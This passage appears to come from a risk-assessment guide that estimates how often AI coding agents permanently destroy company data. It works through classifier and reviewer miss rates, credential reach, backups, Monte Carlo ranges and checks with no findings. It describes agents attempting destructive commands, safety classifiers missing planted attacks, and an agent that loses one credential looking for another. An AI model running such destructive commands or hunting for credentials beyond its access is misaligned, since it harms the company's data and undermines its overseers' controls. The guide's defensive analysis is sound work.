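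The borrowed values come from Anthropic's planted-command test, whose testers and projects may have little in common with the company's. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways, depending on their guardrails and where people use them. The company measured modes and credentials itself, but it did so for ordinary deletion commands, so it is assuming that attempted destructive actions happen under similar conditions.

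### Expected losses

Weighting the miss rates by each mode's share of attempts gives a pass-through factor of 0.857 for the loose class and 0.268 for the careful class.

| Step | Loose class | Careful class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Share that gets past the checks | 0.857 | 0.268 | |
| Destructive commands that run | 5.14 | 4.82 | 9.96 |
| Production credential in reach | 0.7 | 0.05 | |
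| Production losses | 3.60 | 0.24 | 3.84 |
| No usable copy | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
| Permanent losses | 2.16 | 0.02 | 2.18 |

The company should expect about two permanent losses a year, more than twenty times its limit. The careful class accounts for three-quarters of the attempts and almost half of the commands that run, but only about 1 per cent of the permanent losses.

An analyst who ignored the classes and averaged each condition over all sessions would get 24 × 0.327 × 0.115 × 0.15, or 0.14 losses a year. That is one loss every seven years, close enough to the limit that the company might do nothing. The estimate is too low partly because it averages over sessions instead of attempts. Loose sessions are 10 per cent of sessions but 25 per cent of attempts, and averaging over attempts raises the result to 0.48. That is still too low by a factor of between four and five, because the conditions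 occur together.

### Which change helps most

The company is considering several changes to the loose class: moving every session to auto mode, removing enough credentials to bring the sessions' reach down to 0.1, or improving backups until only a tenth of losses lack a usable copy. The table gives the permanent losses that would remain across the whole company. The second column uses the borrowed miss rate for the classifier, and the other two use the higher miss rates from other tests of similar classifiers.

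| Change to the loose class | Classifier misses 11% | Misses 17% | Misses 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.20 | 2.32 |
| Bypass sessions move to manual mode | 2.01 | 2.03 | 2.15 |
| All sessions in auto mode | 0.30 | 0.46 | 1.42 |
| Credential reach cut to 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| No usable copy cut to 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Auto mode and fewer credentials | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
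| Fewer credentials and better backups | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

No single change brings the company under its limit of 0.1. Banning bypass mode has almost no effect if the developers go back to approving commands by hand. Switching to auto mode, with a miss rate of 11 per cent, is the best single change and probably also the easiest to make, because it is one setting.

Auto mode ranks first only if the classifier misses less than about 12 per cent of destructive commands. Above that, the credential change does better, and above about 14 per cent, so do better backups. The borrowed miss rate is too uncertain to show which side of these thresholds the company is on. The classifier missed 116 of 1,053 commands, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 9 to 13 per cent from sampling error alone.

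The larger problem is that the 89 per cent block rate comes from test commands. The 17 per cent miss rate comes from real sessions, but from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The classifier has also changed since then. In a third test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 12 per cent of these attacks before improvements and 7 per cent after, and says that the 7 per cent should not be taken as the rate on real traffic.

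The credential and backup changes hardly depend on the classifier, so a cautious company would start with them. They could still fail, because an agent that loses one credential may look for another, and a backup it can't reach today may become reachable later.

The company also has to check that a change worked. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to deploy, and recommends running the same test with a safeguard off and then on. In a hypothetical example, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests that 4 per cent of the risk remains. Srivastava instead divides the highest plausible rate with the safeguard by the lowest plausible rate without it, which gives 41 per cent. A test of that size therefore supports a claim that the safeguard removes more than half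 of the risk, but not that it removes nearly all of it.

### A range for each input

The figure of 2.18 is more precise than the inputs allow. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring's *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes how NASA analysts put ranges on failure rates. They often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. It suits quantities that can't be negative and might be several times larger than expected. An error factor sets the width of the range. If the central value is 6 and the error factor is 10, there is a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below 0.6 and the same chance that it is above 60.

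People tend to estimate ranges that are too narrow. According to Britton and colleagues, experts asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles are likely to give values closer to the 25th and 75th. Suppose the company's engineers say that the loose class makes between 2 and 18 attempts a year, a factor of three either side of 6. If that range covers only the middle half of the possibilities, the error factor is about 15, and the company settles on 10.

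The other inputs have much smaller error factors, because most of them were measured and because a probability that is already high can't rise far. The careful class's conditions are held fixed, since doubling any one of them adds only about 0.02 losses a year.

| Input | 5th percentile | Central value | 95th percentile | Losses a year if only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, both classes | 2.4 | 24 | 240 | 0.22 to 21.8 |
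| No usable copy, loose class | 0.43 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 1.57 to 3.05 |
| Credential in reach, loose class | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 1.75 to 2.72 |
| Gets past the checks, loose class | 0.75 | 0.857 | 0.99 | 1.90 to 2.51 |

The low value in the last row applies if the company's reviewers catch about 40 per cent of dangerous commands, and the high value applies if the reviewers and the classifier catch almost none.

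A Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges by trying many possible sets of values:

1. Draw a random value for each input from its distribution, and replace any probability above 1 with 1. Scale the attempts in both classes by the same amount, on the assumption that one model drives both.
2. Calculate the permanent losses in each class and add them.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the results.
4. Read off the 500th, 5,000th and 9,500th results as the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile.

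For this company, they come out at roughly 0.2, 2.2 and 23 losses a year. A spreadsheet can run the simulation, but there is also a shortcut. When lognormal values multiply together, the squares of the logarithms of their error factors add up:

(ln EF)² = (ln 10)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.25)² + (ln 1.15)² = 5.48

EF, the error factor of the result, is about 10.4. The attempt rate accounts for 5.30 of the 5.48, or 97 per cent. *Simplified Uncertainty Analysis of LOPA Results* (2013) describes a related technique, variance contribution analysis, which relies on sensitivity calculations.

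The attempt rate therefore affects the result far more than anything else. But it multiplies every row of the table of changes equally, so an error in it can't change the order of the rows. If the company learned that 24 attempts was exactly right, the range would narrow to between 1.4 and 3.3, and the backups would be the condition most worth measuring again.

The long upper tail also raises the mean to about 6 losses a year, well above the median of 2.2. Many aerospace analysts treat their central figure as the mean. Britton and colleagues recommend treating it as the median, because if the mean is held fixed, widening the range shifts most of the distribution downwards, and greater uncertainty then makes a system look safer. Treating 2.2 as the mean here would lower the median to 0.8.

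The choice affects whether the company meets its limit. With auto mode and fewer credentials in the loose class, the median is 0.06 losses a year but the mean is about 0.18, and there is nearly a 40 per cent chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1. A manager told only the median would think the company had a comfortable margin. Given the tenfold uncertainty that Bridges and colleagues expect in any such calculation, a fair report of today's risk would be "about two losses a year, but possibly ten times as many or a tenth as many".

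### Whether published methods assume independence

The estimate assumes that the conditions are independent within each class. The closest published formula makes a similar assumption. Karim and colleagues call their method FRIESA-K, and they calculate the risk along one path that a failure could take:

risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

F is the frequency of the threat, R is how easily it reaches the system, E is how easy the weakness is to exploit, S is the severity, and A is how far the damage spreads. K is the chance of catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. Karim and colleagues calculate K with a Markov model, in which the system moves at random between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. The controls change the rates of these moves. In their example of a bank's loan-processing agent, K is 1.34, so the controls reduce the chance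 of catastrophe by about a quarter.

The equivalent for the loose class is 1 divided by the pass-through factor. This gives 1.17 today and would give 9.1 if every session were in auto mode. Deriving K from a model helps when timing matters, for example if a monitor has seconds to stop a deletion, because the company's formula doesn't include time.

Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the terms in the numerator as independent, and that correlation between them can bias the result. A company that described all its sessions as one path with average values would repeat the mistake that produced 0.14. Using two paths, one for each class, would avoid most of that error. The model's scores are also uncalibrated, so the bank agent's 966,412 and a warehouse robot's 2,563,283 are not amounts of money or counts of accidents. When the researchers simulated uncertainty in the inputs,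 the ranges widened, but the robot still ranked as riskier.

Srivastava takes the stricter position that nobody should assume independence without evidence. The factors in R-BED are conditional, like those in the harm formula. Where an analyst has only separate probabilities, Srivastava reports the lowest and highest joint values consistent with them, the same bounds that apply to a company with only averages. Applied within each class, with attempts held at 24, they give:

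| Situation | Losses a year if conditions are independent within classes | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.18 | 0.94 to 4.5 |
| Auto mode and fewer credentials in the loose class | 0.06 | 0 to 1.5 |

Today's estimate is well supported. The three conditions are so common in the loose class that they must occur together in at least 16 per cent of its attempts, which alone means 0.94 losses a year. The estimate after the two changes is much weaker, because small probabilities leave more room for overlap. Up to 0.9 of the 1.5 losses would come from the careful class if every attempt with a credential in reach also got past the checks and hit a database with no usable copy. That seems unlikely, but the separate measurements don't rule it out. Once the company has repaired the loose class, it should take its next joint sample from the careful class.

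### When a check finds nothing

The careful class's values of 0.05 and 0.1 come from checks that found no problems. The company looked for production credentials at 60 deletion commands and found none. It also checked 30 databases and found a usable copy of each. Entering zero for both values would have removed the class from the estimate.

A statistical rule gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean result. If a condition holds with probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives:

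p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. After 60 clean credential checks, the company can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent. For 30 clean backup checks, the limit is about 10 per cent.

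The number of checks needed rises quickly as the claim gets stronger. Srivastava calculates that it takes 29 clean trials to show that a rate is below 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. The company should decide which limit it needs to show before it starts, so that it doesn't choose one afterwards to fit the number of checks it has run.

A year without a permanent loss would be weak evidence that the company's rate is low. By the same rule, the upper limit would still be 3 losses a year, which is higher than the estimate of 2.18. Even if 2.18 is exactly right, there is an 11 per cent chance of a year without a loss. To show from losses alone that the rate is below 0.1 a year, the company would need 30 years without one, and no agent or company will stay the same for that long. But the company can check its conditions hundreds of times a month, which is the practical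 reason to estimate them separately.

A log with no attempted destructive actions would be more informative than a year without losses. If the company reviewed all 20,000 loose sessions and found none, the upper limit on the rate of attempts would be 1.5 per 10,000 sessions, half the rate it assumed. If it found six, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 2 to 13 attempts, far narrower than the assumed range of 0.6 to 60.

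These limits hold only if the checks are independent and would detect the problem. If the review recognises only half of all attempts, the limit doubles to 3 per 10,000. If the 60 credential checks came from three developers whose machines never change, they are closer to three observations, and the limit rises from 5 to 63 per cent.

### Keeping the estimate current

Bridges and colleagues complain that companies rarely notice when a condition changes. This matters even more at a software company, where the values can change within weeks. Claude Code's version number went from 2.1.205 in mid-July 2026 to 2.1.322 by 12 November, and its default permission mode changed in between. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) has needed two rounds of corrections since its first release, partly to keep up with the default.

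AIChE notes that some companies record sources and calculations beside each probability, as well as the value itself. An agent estimate also needs a date, an owner and a list of the events that should prompt a new measurement. The company's register might look like this:

| Value | Source and date | Owner | Measure again after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rates | Engineers' judgement, November 2026 | Head of engineering | A new model, or a year of logs |
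| Mode shares | Agent logs, October 2026 | Developer tools team | A change of default, or a new agent tool |
| Human miss rate | Anthropic's test, published August 2026 | Security team | A redesigned prompt, or a test of the company's own |
| Classifier miss rate | The same test | Security team | A new classifier, or a new agent model |
| Credential reach | Scans, November 2026 | Platform team | A new tool server, or a change in who has production access |
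| No usable copy | Restore drills, November 2026 | Database team | A new database, or a change to backup settings |

Srivastava proposes a similar register in which a change to a component affects only the evidence that depends on it. Each entry lists the components it relies on and how critical each one is. A major update to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor update requires a new test, and a patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. A new agent model would therefore require new attempt rates and miss rates, but the results of the restore drills would still be valid. Srivastava presents these rules as illustrative defaults, and nobody has yet tested whether they improve decisions.

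Srivastava points out that, under these rules, many small patches can add up to a large change without ever triggering a test. This could easily happen with Claude Code, where every release between 2.1.205 and 2.1.322 looks like a patch from its version number. A company should therefore treat a change of default as a major change whatever the version number, and give every value an expiry date. When a value expires, it goes back to 1 until someone measures it again. If the careful class's credential scans lapsed, its expected losses would rise from 0.02 to 0.48 a year, which should give the platform team a reason to run them.

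The register should also record which class each session belongs to. Suppose a team that accounts for 5 per cent of the careful sessions adopts a new agent, turns on bypass mode, and manages its passwords and backups as badly as teams in the loose class do. Expected losses would rise from 2.18 to 3.15 a year. The register's probabilities would still be correct for each class, but it would list 9,000 sessions as careful when they now belong in the loose class.
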